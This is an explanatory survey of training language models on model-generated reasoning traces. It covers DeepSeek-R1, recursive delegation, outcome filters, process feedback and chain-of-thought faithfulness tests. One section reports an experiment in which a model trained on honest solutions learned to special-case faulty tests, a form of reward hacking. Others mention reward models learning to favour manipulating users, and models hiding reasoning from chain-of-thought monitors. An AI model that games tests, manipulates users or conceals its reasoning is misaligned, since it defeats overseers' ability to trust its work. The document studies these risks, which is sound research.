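1. Developers fine-tuned the base model on thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational, "human-aligned" style.
2. They applied reinforcement learning as before, with an extra reward equal to the share of words in the target language.
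3. The resulting model wrote many candidate solutions. Developers kept the best, added material that did not involve reasoning, and fine-tuned the model on about 800,000 examples, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024).
4. They applied reinforcement learning again, now also rewarding helpful and harmless answers to general questions.

The first stage brought human preferences about reasoning back into the training data. The third stage is self-training, as in STaR, but on a much larger scale. Nature Asia describes the difference between R1 and R1-Zero as a stage of additional training under human supervision, and gives R1's score on the mathematics test as 79.8 per cent, about two points above R1-Zero's. The readable examples therefore mattered more for making the traces usable than for solving competition problems. The reward for keeping to one language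 lowered performance slightly, but DeepSeek accepted this because people prefer traces they can read.

Even in the last stage, people had little direct influence on the steps. To train the judge of helpfulness, DeepSeek had its DeepSeek-V3 model compare pairs of answers, and kept 66,000 pairs where the preference was clear. This judge scored only the final summary of each answer, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. The judge of harmlessness also checked the reasoning, but for risky content rather than mistakes.

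### Training a model to delegate

R1 writes all its reasoning as one long text, whereas Ought's design gave each subquestion its own workspace. To train a model to use separate workspaces, developers need traces in which it takes actions, such as running a search or passing a subtask to another model call.

*ReAct* (2022) prompted models to alternate between reasoning and actions such as searches, and concluded that further progress would require more high-quality human annotations. In *ReST meets ReAct* (2023), Renat Aksitov and colleagues instead applied self-improvement to an agent that reasons over several steps. *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve At Web Agent Tasks* (2024) did the same for agents that operate websites.

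*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) brought delegation closer to the 2018 design. A program stores the text attached to a question, which may run to millions of words, as a variable, and the model sees only its length and a short extract. This variable serves the same purpose as the pointers in Ought's workspaces. The model then writes code to inspect the text, cut it into pieces and send each piece with a question to another model call. The code stores the replies in further variables and can combine them into an answer. A short loop can create thousands of subquestions, so the model does not have to write each one out.

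The researchers first tried this with prompting alone, using GPT-5 as the main model and the smaller GPT-5-mini to answer the subquestions. The table shows scores out of 100 on four tests with long inputs.

| Test | GPT-5 alone | Text stored as a variable, no delegation | One level of delegation | Three levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a large body of code | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 58.0 |
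| Research questions across 1,000 documents | 0.0 | 88.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 |
| Classifying and counting nearly every line of a text | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Comparing nearly every pair of lines | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

In the first two tests, most of the improvement came from storing the text as a variable, partly because some or all of the inputs were too long for GPT-5 to read. Delegation helped most when the answer depended on nearly every line. Madhwal and colleagues had found that strong models gain little from subquestions when answering short factual questions. These results suggest that decomposition is still useful when the material is too long or too dense for one call.

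Models do not always choose good decompositions. On a test of long chains of reasoning, delegation raised GPT-5.2's overall score from 38.7 to 50.6 per cent but lowered its mathematics score from 26.0 to 5.6 per cent. When the researchers added hints on how to split up the problems, the overall score rose to 65.6 per cent and the mathematics score to 32.0 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to delegate better. A much larger model from the same family, Qwen3-Coder-480B, worked through 750 tasks and produced 2,250 traces, with Qwen3-8B answering the subquestions. The researchers discarded traces that scored zero or ended after a single turn, which left 1,072. This filter is weaker than STaR's because a partly correct answer could pass. They turned each of the larger model's moves into a training example, paired with the full context that preceded it.

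The larger model often confused two commands for returning a final answer, and copying this mistake hurt the small model. The researchers wrote a program to correct such errors before training. After the equivalent of 48 hours of computation on one high-end chip, the small model scored a median of 28 per cent higher than before on the four tests, although its training tasks came from a different dataset. It also ran more than three times as fast because it made fewer mistakes.

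This set-up closely matches the human predictor of 2018, except that the larger model replaces the expert. The researchers trained only the model that delegates because they reasoned that a general model can already answer subquestions.

In a separate experiment, they trained the even smaller Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning on its own attempts. The task was to find and reproduce particular passages in a long text, so a program could check the answers. Training used texts of up to about 64,000 tokens with two relevant passages, and the improvement carried over to texts of up to a million tokens with eight.

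*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) studies models that learn to open and close workspaces within their own output. When the model starts a subproblem, it sees only that subproblem's text, and when it finishes, only the answer returns to the wider problem. A function Π selects the visible part of everything written so far, and the condition Π(Π(x)) = Π(x) ensures that applying it again reveals no further text. This formalizes the isolation Ought wanted between workspaces.

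Companies have also begun to train delegation in commercial models. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, identifies Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, as the clearest public example. Moonshot used reinforcement learning to train an orchestrator, the model that hands out the work, whose possible actions include creating a sub-agent. The company reports up to 100 sub-agents and 1,500 coordinated steps in a single task. A measure called Critical Steps penalises the orchestrator for splitting up work without making real progress in parallel. Anthropic's Claude Code also has sub-agents, but the survey does not treat its documentation as evidence that Anthropic trained delegation in this way.

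*SwarmBench* (2026) gives some independent evidence about the result by measuring how many sub-agents each model ran at once and how much time this saved compared with doing the same work in sequence. For example, finishing three ten-minute subtasks in ten minutes by running them side by side is a threefold speedup. Kimi K2.5 ran the most sub-agents at once but saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. A model trained to delegate frequently may still not divide the work well.

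### Its own traces or another model's

"Model-generated traces" can refer to two different arrangements, and several of these projects used both.

| Model in training | Who wrote the traces | What decided which traces counted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J in STaR | GPT-J, from human exemplars | A correct final answer |
| PaLM 2 in ReST-EM | The same PaLM 2 model | A correct answer or passing the tests |
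| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | R1-Zero | Rewards for a correct answer and the right format |
| Qwen3-8B as a recursive model | Qwen3-Coder-480B, with Qwen3-8B answering subquestions | A score above zero and more than one turn |
| Qwen3-4B as a recursive model | Qwen3-4B | A reward that a program could check |
| Kimi K2.5's orchestrator | The orchestrator | Reinforcement learning that also penalised false parallel work |

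A model that trains on its own traces can learn only from problems it sometimes solves, but a stronger teacher can supply solutions to harder ones. When Singh and colleagues trained the small PaLM 2 model on the large one's solutions, it did better than when it trained on its own, probably because the large model had solved more of the training problems. Even with one solution per problem, the large model's solutions worked better than human ones. DeepSeek likewise trained several smaller models on R1's reasoning, and they outperformed the original versions.

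A teacher's traces also contain its habits, such as the confused commands in Qwen3-Coder's, and some traits can pass to a student in less visible ways. A model that trains on its own traces has no outside source of new methods, but it also has no unfamiliar style to imitate. A developer who describes data only as "synthetic" doesn't say whether it came from a teacher or from the model itself.

### The human work that remains

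People now write very few of the steps. STaR's main tests began with about ten exemplars per task, and R1 began with thousands of readable examples, far fewer than the 800,000 used later. Nobody judges the individual steps in the main loop of any of these methods. Zhang and colleagues used a program to correct some steps, but it corrected only the form of the commands.

Humans still do most of the design of the traces. Researchers decided that R1-Zero should reason between tags and that a recursive model should see only a short extract of its input. Zhang and colleagues found that examples of decomposition in the prompt clearly improved GPT-5's first attempt to split up a task, even when the examples came from an unrelated task.

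People mainly supply the problems and a way to recognise a correct solution. Singh and colleagues listed both as limitations of their method, since someone has to collect problems for each new task and provide a reward, preferably one a program can calculate. Developers can sometimes do without an answer key. In 2022, Jiaxin Huang and colleagues had a model answer each question several times and treated the most common answer as correct, but this fails when the model usually makes the same mistake.

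An outcome filter works best where the answer is already known or a program can test it. The successes in mathematics and programming show that models can do without human steps when the result can be checked reliably. A problem like designing a transit system lacks such a check, and these successes don't show what should replace it.

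## Does a correct final answer show that the steps were sound?

The outcome filters in STaR and ReST-EM and the reward in R1-Zero rely on correct answers coming mostly from sound traces, in which every step is correct and the steps together support the answer. But a model can also reach the right answer by guessing or by making two mistakes that cancel out.

### How many flawed traces pass the filter

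Let s be the share of a model's traces that are sound. Let a be the chance that a sound trace passes the outcome filter, and b the chance that a flawed one does. Sound traces that pass then make up sa of all traces, and flawed traces that pass make up (1 − s)b, so among the traces the filter keeps,

flawed share = (1 − s)b ÷ (sa + (1 − s)b)

In an invented example, s = 0.6, a = 0.95 and b = 0.2. Out of 1,000 traces, 600 are sound and 570 of those pass. Of the 400 flawed traces, 80 pass. The filter therefore keeps 650 traces, of which about 12 per cent are flawed, down from 40 per cent before filtering. The developer cannot identify the 80 flawed traces from their final answers, because all 650 answers are correct.

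A sound trace can fail an answer check because the answer key is wrong. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test for AI. The official answers to 16 of them were incorrect or physically impossible. A filter that used this key would discard good solutions and might keep bad ones.

The value of b depends largely on how easy the answer is to guess. The next table keeps s = 0.6 and a = 0.95 and, in every row but the last, assumes that every flawed trace ends in a blind guess.

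| Form of the answer | b | Flawed share of the traces kept |
|---|---|---|
| One of 1,000 equally likely numbers | 0.001 | 0.07% |
| One of five options | 0.2 | 12% |
| Yes or no | 0.5 | 26% |
| Already marked in the prompt | 0.95 | 40% |

Multiple-choice questions such as those in CommonsenseQA therefore let many more flawed traces through than questions with an open numerical answer. Models often guess better than chance, since they may rule out two implausible options without understanding the question. The last row corresponds to STaR's rationalization, where the model sees the correct answer before it writes its reasoning. If flawed traces then pass as often as sound ones, the filter does not increase the share of sound traces.

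Guessing becomes more of a problem when a model makes many attempts at each question. A model that guesses blindly on a five-option question has a 99.9 per cent chance of being right at least once in 32 attempts, the number ReST-EM used for each mathematics problem. Every trace kept for that question would be flawed, even if the average for the whole dataset looked good.

The filter checks only the final answer, so it can't separate traces with sound steps from flawed traces that reach the correct answer. Generating more samples adds more of both kinds in the same proportion. To lower the share of flawed traces, a developer has to use questions that are harder to get right by accident, or check the steps directly.

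### Outcome and process feedback on the same problems

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, measured how often this happens in practice. They worked at DeepMind with a language model of 70 billion parameters and the GSM8K problems, whose answers are whole numbers. The two main training conditions were:

- Outcome feedback: the researchers ran a version of the STaR loop, with five worked examples in the prompt and 96 solutions to each training problem.
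- Process feedback: they fine-tuned the same model on the full solutions that people had written for the dataset.

At test time, each model again wrote 96 solutions per problem. A program found the most common answer and picked one of the solutions that gave it. In a second version of the test, a reward model (another language model, which scores a solution after each step) chose the solution instead. There were two reward models, one trained on final answers and the other on people's labels of individual steps.

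For each model, annotators then read solutions to 200 problems that it had answered correctly and looked for the first major mistake. They counted a step as a major mistake if it stated something incorrect, or if the model could no longer reach a correct solution without undoing it. The trace error is the percentage of correctly answered problems whose solution contains a major mistake.

| Training | How the program chose a solution | Final-answer error (%) | Trace error (%) |
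|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome feedback | Most common answer | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| Human solutions | Most common answer | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| Human solutions, then outcome feedback | Most common answer | 20.2 | 12.1 |
| Outcome feedback | Reward model trained on answers | 16.6 | 12.4 |
| Human solutions | Reward model trained on answers | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| Human solutions | Reward model trained on steps | 14.1 | 3.5 |

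The model trained on outcomes and the model trained on human solutions got almost the same number of answers right. Outcome feedback needed only one to four tokens of human-supplied answer per question, instead of hundreds. But about one in five of the outcome-trained model's correct answers came with a flawed solution, compared with one in nine for the model trained on human solutions.

The size of that gap is uncertain because the annotators often disagreed. If a mistake counts only when both raters marked it, the trace error is 4.8 per cent for the model trained on human solutions and 7.9 per cent for the other model. If one rater is enough, the figures are 18.0 and 31.7 per cent. The model trained on human solutions also did better when a reward model chose the solutions. Adding outcome feedback after the human solutions raised the trace error slightly, but the increase was not statistically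 significant.

Some of the mistakes were also fairly mild. In one example that the researchers chose because it was bad, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the model has to work out how many masks he uses in two days. It correctly calculated 6 masks a day, then wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day", and multiplied by two to get 12. A student would find this nonsensical sentence a poor explanation, but the arithmetic is correct, which is very different from reaching the answer by luck.

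The reward model trained only on final answers complicates the contrast between the two kinds of feedback, because it agreed with people's labels of the steps more often (85 per cent) than with the answer labels it had learned from (77 per cent). Uesato and colleagues suspected that recognising a correct step was easier for the reward model than working out the final answer. When they trained the prompted model on the solutions this reward model scored highest, instead of on every solution with a correct answer, trace error fell from 12.4 to 5.5 per cent.

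Correct answers therefore carry some information about the steps, which a simple filter wastes. The researchers warned that this may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step rarely leads to the right answer (b is small in the notation above). By contrast, if a system is scored by its users' reported satisfaction, manipulating them may raise the score, and a reward model trained on those scores could learn to favour manipulation.

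### Harder problems and newer models

GSM8K is easy by current standards. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examined solutions to problems of increasing difficulty, up to mathematical Olympiad level. The solutions came from twelve open models in the Qwen and Llama families. Three annotators with doctoral-level expertise in mathematics read each solution and marked the earliest wrong step. If they disagreed, up to two more read it, and the researchers discarded the solution unless three agreed.

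| Source of the problems | Solutions with a correct answer | Share of these with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 200 | 3.5% |
| MATH | 500 | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 500 | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | 500 | 51.8% |

On the hardest set, more than half of the correct answers came with a wrong step. The rate rose with difficulty for every model, and no model was much worse than the rest. This fits the formula because s is smaller on harder problems, so even a low b leaves a larger flawed share.

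Steps also counted as wrong if they lacked a necessary condition or justification, so some of these solutions may have been incomplete rather than false. The annotators also found the work hard. Even though they had reference solutions, the researchers discarded about 30 per cent of all the solutions because the annotators didn't agree on them. The figures therefore cover only the solutions on which experts agreed.

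Some flawed solutions with correct answers matter much more than others. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) sorts such solutions from a small Qwen3 model trained on outcomes into several kinds. In one kind, the error doesn't affect the answer. For example, the model finds x = −5 when x is 5, but the question asks only for the absolute value. In another kind, an invalid method happens to give the right number. The most worrying kind is what the paper calls "miracle steps", where the correct expression suddenly appears with no derivation after some confused or invalid steps.

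Yeadon and colleagues tested much stronger models, having GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solve 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam in numbered steps. The set had no multiple-choice questions and used corrected answers where the official ones were wrong. Physicists annotated most of the 237 traces, language models annotated all of them in a separate debate, and the lead author settled disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label.

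| | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| No false step | 130 | 0 |
| At least one false step | 24 | 83 |

These counts give the formula's three quantities. The share of traces without a false step is 130 ÷ 237, or 55 per cent. All 130 reached the correct answer, so a = 1. Of the 107 traces with a false step, 24 also reached it, so b is about 0.22. An outcome filter would keep 154 traces, and 16 per cent of them would contain a false step, close to the result for the invented numbers.

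That percentage is not directly comparable with the ones from *ProcessBench*. Yeadon and colleagues did not count an omitted proof as an error, whereas *Beyond Correctness* (2025) prompts a model judge to look for flaws that include skipped steps and random guessing. They also recorded the first false step even if it did not affect the answer, so some of the 24 traces may contain only a harmless error. The lead author decided the label for 16 of the 24. Still, models released in 2026 continue to have this problem, at least on questions near the limit of their ability.

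### The case that rewarding answers improves the steps

The formula also supports a more optimistic view, because filtering raises the share of sound traces whenever a is greater than b. In the invented example, the share rises from 60 to 88 per cent. If the fine-tuned model then produced sound traces 88 per cent of the time, and a and b stayed the same, about 3 per cent of the traces kept after a second round would be flawed.

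Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, proved a similar result for R1-Zero's training method, which compares each attempt with the rest of its group. They assume that a is greater than b, because pretraining has given the model some sense of which conclusions follow from which steps, and that the group is large. With σ as the standard deviation of the rewards, the average advantages are

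sound traces: (1 − s)(a − b) ÷ σ

flawed traces: −s(a − b) ÷ σ

The average advantage is always positive for sound traces and negative for flawed ones, so training makes sound traces more likely on average. With the invented numbers, the averages are about 0.63 and −0.94. But the theorem describes only these group averages. A flawed trace that happens to reach the right answer gets an advantage of about 0.73, the same as a sound trace with the right answer, so training reinforces it too.

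Wen and colleagues wanted to settle a dispute about whether this kind of training teaches a model anything new. Researchers often measure Pass@K, the chance that at least one of K attempts has the correct answer. In 2025, Yue and colleagues found that models trained with such rewards do better than their base models on a single attempt, but the base models overtake them when K is large. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model already contained all the correct lines of reasoning and training only made it find them more quickly.

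Wen and colleagues replied that Pass@K gives too much credit to luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so even blind guessing would succeed at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64 per cent of the time. Their alternative, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if its chain of thought is correct as well as its answer. Suppose a model makes n attempts at a problem, of which c have the correct answer and d have both the correct answer and correct reasoning. Then

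Pass@K = 1 − (n − c choose K) ÷ (n choose K)

CoT-Pass@K = 1 − (n − d choose K) ÷ (n choose K)

where "n choose K" is the number of ways to pick K attempts out of n. If 4 of 10 attempts have the right answer but only one of those is properly reasoned, Pass@2 is 67 per cent and CoT-Pass@2 is 20 per cent.

They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version that other researchers had trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics. The base model caught up on Pass@K, as Yue and colleagues had found, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead on CoT-Pass@K for every K up to 1,024 on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems. The 2025 problems are the better test because they appeared after the base model's training data ended.

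The researchers also repeated the training themselves to see when the improvement began. The share of correct answers with correct reasoning rose from the start of training and kept rising. This is good evidence against the idea that rewarding answers only teaches a model to guess better.

Correct final answers don't show that flawed traces have gone away. After 180 training steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time, but a substantial fraction of those responses still contained flawed reasoning. On the harder questions, accuracy rose faster than the quality of the reasoning behind the correct answers. Wen and colleagues said that improving this quality was slow and difficult.

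The results also depend on the judge. There were too many long solutions to read by hand, so the researchers used a model with 8 billion parameters to judge the reasoning. They ran it several times on each solution, reported results under strict and lenient voting rules, and checked some of its verdicts on the hardest problems by hand. These measures guard against random errors better than against mistakes that the judge always misses. The advantage was also less visible on two easier sets of problems, and the trained model did not improve on Minerva, which includes many physics problems.

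The title of a 2026 paper that cites Wen and colleagues states that *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*. The theorem does not provide a guarantee against every type of flaw. It requires a to exceed b, which Wen and colleagues acknowledge can fail when a model has a bias from pretraining that is wrong but happens to give the right answer. Training would then strengthen the bias. Even if a exceeds b on average, one bad habit may lead to the right answer nearly every time, and an outcome reward would not discourage it.

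### Correct code with the wrong reasoning

A trace can also teach a model something unwanted even when its answer is right for good reasons. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout, 2025), published on the forum LessWrong, describes an experiment on reward hacking, where a model exploits the way people score it instead of doing the task they intended. The model was trained only on honest solutions, yet it cheated more afterwards.

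The task was to write short programs. Each prompt included test cases, one of which was wrong, so a program could pass every test only by treating that case as a special exception. The researchers counted such an exception as a hack. They built the training set as follows:

1. They gave GPT-4o-mini a system prompt (a standing instruction that comes before the user's request) telling it to pass the tests even if this required special exceptions. With this instruction, 28 per cent of its programs were hacks.
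2. They drew ten solutions per problem, used a language model to identify the hacks, and chose at random one solution that was not a hack. They then read through much of the data and removed two or three hacks that the judge had missed. This left 146 examples.
3. They deleted the system prompt from the examples and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on what remained.

When they then tested the model on new problems of the same kind, it hacked significantly more often than before training. A model trained with the system prompt left in place hacked less often than before, as expected from honest examples. Training on honest solutions without the prompt produced nearly as much hacking as training on only hacks with the prompt in place. One commenter considered this comparison misleading, because a model trained with the prompt may learn to hack only when asked to.

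*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* attributes the increase to the reasoning that came before the code. In half of the traces the model mentioned the test cases, in 32 per cent it stated an intention to pass them, and in 20 per cent it noted that one was incorrect. In one trace, the task was to return the largest of three numbers. The model wrote that it would return the first number in certain cases to satisfy the faulty test, then wrote a correct program without that exception. An outcome filter accepts this trace, and the new model, trained on it without the system prompt, learns to bring up special exceptions unprompted.

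STaR's rationalization has a different purpose, but it also removes part of the prompt, the correct answer, before training. Any effect the removed text had on the reasoning remains in the training data.

The researchers tried only this programming task and a multiple-choice version of it. They thought their procedure was almost certainly not why leading models hack today. When they trained other models on the same data, hacking rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked a lot to begin with. In every model, however, removing the system prompt led to more hacking than keeping it.

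A commenter on *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* also pointed out that the training data excluded all hacks while the test did not, so the two differed more than the researchers had claimed. Other commenters suggested training on the programs without the reasoning. If hacking still rose, the reasoning could not be the main cause. The researchers agreed that the test would be valuable but had not run it.

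### When there is no answer key

All of these filters compare an answer with something known to be right. Uesato and colleagues recommend outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and process feedback elsewhere. But process feedback requires someone who understands the work well enough to judge it. For example, a developer can train a system to lay out computer chips by measuring the chips' power consumption and area, but judging each layout decision takes detailed knowledge of chip design.

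For a question such as how to design a transit system, a person or a model has to judge which traces to keep. The formula still applies, but a is now the chance that the judge accepts a sound trace, and b is the chance that it accepts a flawed one. Yeadon and colleagues tested whether eight models could tell if a physics trace contained a false step. Without the answer, the models' balanced accuracy averaged 0.637, where 0.5 is chance. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the share of flawed traces caught and the share of clean traces passed, so a exceeded b by only about 27 percentage points, compared with 75 in the invented example.

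Giving the judges the correct answer raised the average to 0.796, but most of the gain came from checking the conclusion. The share of flawed traces with wrong answers that they caught rose by 30 percentage points. The researchers found no evidence of improvement on flawed traces with correct answers.

False answers also misled the judges. When the researchers presented a trace's own wrong answer as correct, the judges flagged that trace 66 percentage points less often than when they had the true answer, and less often even than when they had no answer. This matters for developers who create a substitute answer key, for instance by treating a model's most common answer as correct. If that answer is wrong, a second model that is given it while checking the steps will tend to approve the mistake.

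People can be poor judges too, as Ought found in its experiment with film reviews. The worst case is a judge who finds flawed traces more convincing than sound ones, perhaps because the flawed ones are simpler or more confidently worded. If such a judge accepts 70 per cent of the sound traces and 80 per cent of the flawed ones, again with invented numbers, filtering raises the flawed share of a set from 40 to 43 per cent. Repeated rounds of training would raise both that share and the judge's approval rate.

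## Do the written steps show how the model reached its answer?

Even a judge who never makes a mistake can check only whether the steps are correct, not whether they led the model to its answer. Suppose a model has memorised that the frog has about 100 million cells. It could write down two correct volumes, divide one by the other and state the number it would have given anyway. That trace is sound but not faithful, because the steps did not produce the answer. A trace can also be faithful but unsound, as when a model looks up the wrong species and calculates its answer from the wrong volumes.

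An unfaithful trace does little harm to someone who only wants the number of cells, but it can mislead someone who reads the trace to predict how the model will behave on other questions, or to find out whether it had a reason it did not write down. Ought's argument that any bad outcome would have to come from endorsed steps also assumes the model really acts through those steps.

### Truncation, inserted errors and hints

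Researchers have no direct record of a model's actual reasoning to compare with the written trace, so they change the trace or the question and see whether the answer changes. Lanham, Chen and colleagues did this at Anthropic in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), using a 175-billion-parameter model and eight multiple-choice tests.

In the first test, the model had to answer from a chain of thought that was cut off after the first sentence, then after the second, and so on. If the model gives the same answer without the reasoning as with all of it, the reasoning probably did not determine the answer. On three sets of school science questions, the chain of thought changed the answer less than 10 per cent of the time. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, it changed the answer more than 60 per cent of the time.

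Their other main test inserts an error into the model's written reasoning. In one AQuA problem, 30 per cent of a fictional population own a television, and 24 per cent of those owners have at least four. The model had correctly worked out that 7.2 per cent of the population own at least four. Its answer clearly depended on the written reasoning, because the answer changed when the researchers replaced the 24 with 20. The model continued from the error to 6 per cent, which was not among the options, so it chose 4.67 per cent.

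In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced a test that adds a biasing feature to the prompt, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B, or exemplars whose correct answers are all A. If the model switches to the favoured option and the trace contains only other reasons, the trace has left out something that affected the answer.

These tests detect different failures. Truncating the reasoning or inserting errors shows whether the model uses the text, but not whether the text is complete. A hint test can reveal an omission, but only of an influence that the researchers planted. Lanham and colleagues also considered whether their model was using the extra text for computation it did not describe, or storing information in the choice of words. Replacing the reasoning with dots brought no gain in accuracy, and rewording it made little difference, which counts against both possibilities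 for that model.

### Does splitting up the question make a trace more faithful?

Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, applied these tests to decomposition traces. They compared an ordinary chain of thought with two ways of splitting up a question such as whether the band The Shins formed before the band Paramore:

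- Chain-of-thought decomposition: the model still writes one continuous text, but as subquestions and answers. It asks when each band formed and answers 1996 and 2004.
- Factored decomposition: one call lists the subquestions, and each goes to a new call that sees nothing else. The first call receives the answers, revises the list and continues until it has enough information. A final call then answers the original question using the subquestions and their answers.

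The model had the same base model as Claude 1.3, Anthropic's 2023 model, and was further trained on human feedback. Every method used the same 14 questions as examples. The researchers tested the model on 300 questions from each of four datasets: HotpotQA (only questions with a yes or no answer), StrategyQA (questions that require combining facts), OpenBookQA (elementary science) and TruthfulQA (questions that many people get wrong because of misconceptions). The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

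| Dataset | Exemplars with answers only | Chain of thought | Chain-of-thought decomposition | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 77.0 | 87.3 | 86.7 | 83.0 |
| StrategyQA | 79.0 | 87.0 | 88.0 | 83.0 |
| OpenBookQA | 88.0 | 91.0 | 90.3 | 85.7 |
| TruthfulQA | 74.7 | 78.7 | 77.3 | 75.3 |
| Average | 79.7 | 86.0 | 85.6 | 81.8 |

Factored decomposition scored about four points lower on average than chain of thought, and on OpenBookQA it did worse than prompting with exemplars that contained no reasoning. One cause was that the model sometimes wrote subquestions that made no sense without the original question, then repeated them instead of fixing them.

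The next table shows the faithfulness test results, averaged over the four datasets. The truncation score is higher when the model needs more of the trace to reach its final answer.

| Test | Exemplars with answers only | Chain of thought | Chain-of-thought decomposition | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation score | – | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers changed by an inserted error | – | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
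| Change in accuracy when the user suggests a wrong answer | −16.6 points | −21.3 points | −29.1 points | −9.2 points |
| Change in accuracy when every exemplar's answer is A | −7.1 points | −1.2 points | −2.8 points | +2.1 points |

Under factored decomposition, the model relied most on its written steps and was least affected by a user's wrong suggestion. The three methods do not differ clearly in the last row, and the researchers attribute the 2.1-point gain to noise.

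Chain-of-thought decomposition had mixed results. Inserted errors changed its answers three times as often as they did with ordinary chain of thought, but a wrong suggestion lowered its accuracy more than that of any other method in the table. Writing in subquestions therefore did not protect the model from the suggestion, and the protection seems to have come from answering them in separate contexts. Radhakrishnan and colleagues still rated chain-of-thought decomposition as more faithful overall than chain of thought, but they weighted the tests equally and made no claim about which matters most.

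### Which routes stay open to a bias

Suppose the user adds that she thinks, wrongly, that The Shins formed after Paramore. If the model writes all its steps in one continuous text, her remark is in its context when it generates the dates, and it may misstate a date to fit the remark. Under factored decomposition, the call that answers "When was the band Paramore formed?" receives only that question, so her remark can't affect the date.

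Her remark can still affect the answer through two other calls. It is in the prompt for the call that generates the subquestions, which might produce a question about when the members of The Shins recorded their first album instead of when the band formed. The subanswers would all be true but would still support the wrong answer. That call could also copy her suggestion into a subquestion. The prompt for the final call includes the original question with her remark, and the final answer can disregard subanswers that don't fit it. Radhakrishnan and colleagues expected this effect to be smaller than if the subanswers themselves were biased. Their experiment does not show how much of the remaining 9.2-point drop came from each route.

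Separate calls also do nothing about a bias the model learned in training, such as a false stereotype, because every call can apply it without prompting from the user.

An appendix to the same paper shows that isolation can also improve a score for the wrong reason. Users described their views and then asked a related question about philosophy, language processing or politics. The model disagreed with the user in 14.7 per cent of answers under factored decomposition and in 4.7 per cent with a chain of thought. A model that ignored the user's views would disagree about half the time. The researchers did not count the difference as a gain in faithfulness, because the model had reasoned openly about what the user believed and so was not hiding the influence. Factored decomposition probably scored better because the model's subquestions did not convey who the user was.

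All these figures come from one model, which is now more than three years old. Newer models may also lose more accuracy from isolation, since Madhwal and colleagues found that separate calls lowered GPT-5.1's accuracy on five of their six datasets. They did not measure faithfulness. For current models, the fact that a worker can't use what it never receives is therefore a stronger argument for separate calls than the size of the 2023 effect.

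### When the task needs the written steps

Lanham and colleagues also found that the reasoning of larger models could be less faithful. On seven of their eight tests, reasoning changed the answers of a model with 13 billion parameters more often than those of one with 175 billion. They suspected that the larger model could often reach the answer without the reasoning. If that held generally, traces would become less informative as models improved.

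A more recent paper, *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (Xin, 2026), found the opposite on a task that models can't do without writing out the steps. Xin had 25 open models track four letters in four numbered boxes through a series of swaps, writing down the full arrangement after each swap. Because the rules determine every arrangement, she could replace one written arrangement with a wrong one and calculate exactly what a model that relied on it would answer.

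The smallest Qwen3 models, with 0.6 billion parameters, followed the altered step in 16 to 18 per cent of cases, compared with 97 to 100 per cent for those with 14 billion. Without written steps, every model competent at the task did no better than chance (1 in 24) once there were four or more swaps. Post-trained models relied on the steps about as much as models that had only been pretrained, except at one size where the post-trained model was also much better at the task.

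A model that can't track the letters can't follow an altered step either, so some of the increase reflects competence. Xin therefore repeated the analysis on only the problems where the model's own steps had been correct up to the altered step, and reliance still rose with size among the competent models. The experiment covers a single artificial task, and she ran the Qwen3 models with extended reasoning switched off.

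The two results are compatible. A large model can answer most school science questions without reasoning in writing, so cutting the written steps has little effect on its answers. When a model does need the written steps to reach an answer, altering them changes that answer.

This difference is central to *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere. Monitorability is how well a reader, usually another model, can detect misbehaviour from a model's chain of thought. The paper gives two reasons to expect it: models need to reason in writing on some tasks, and they tend to do so even on tasks where they don't need to.

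Nearly all leading language models use the Transformer architecture, which computes each token by passing information up through a fixed number of layers. A result from a late layer can return to an early one only if the model writes a token and reads it back. Any long enough series of dependent steps must therefore pass through the written text, where reasoning is harder to hide. People can usually understand that text because the models learned from human language.

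Korbak and colleagues acknowledged that this argument has limits. It implies that some of the reasoning appears in the text, but the incriminating part might be short enough for the model to do without writing it down. The argument also applies only to harmful acts that require long reasoning. They thought many of the most severe risks would require it, such as a model planning ahead to avoid detection, but they left the question open.

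### Do reasoning models mention the hints they use?

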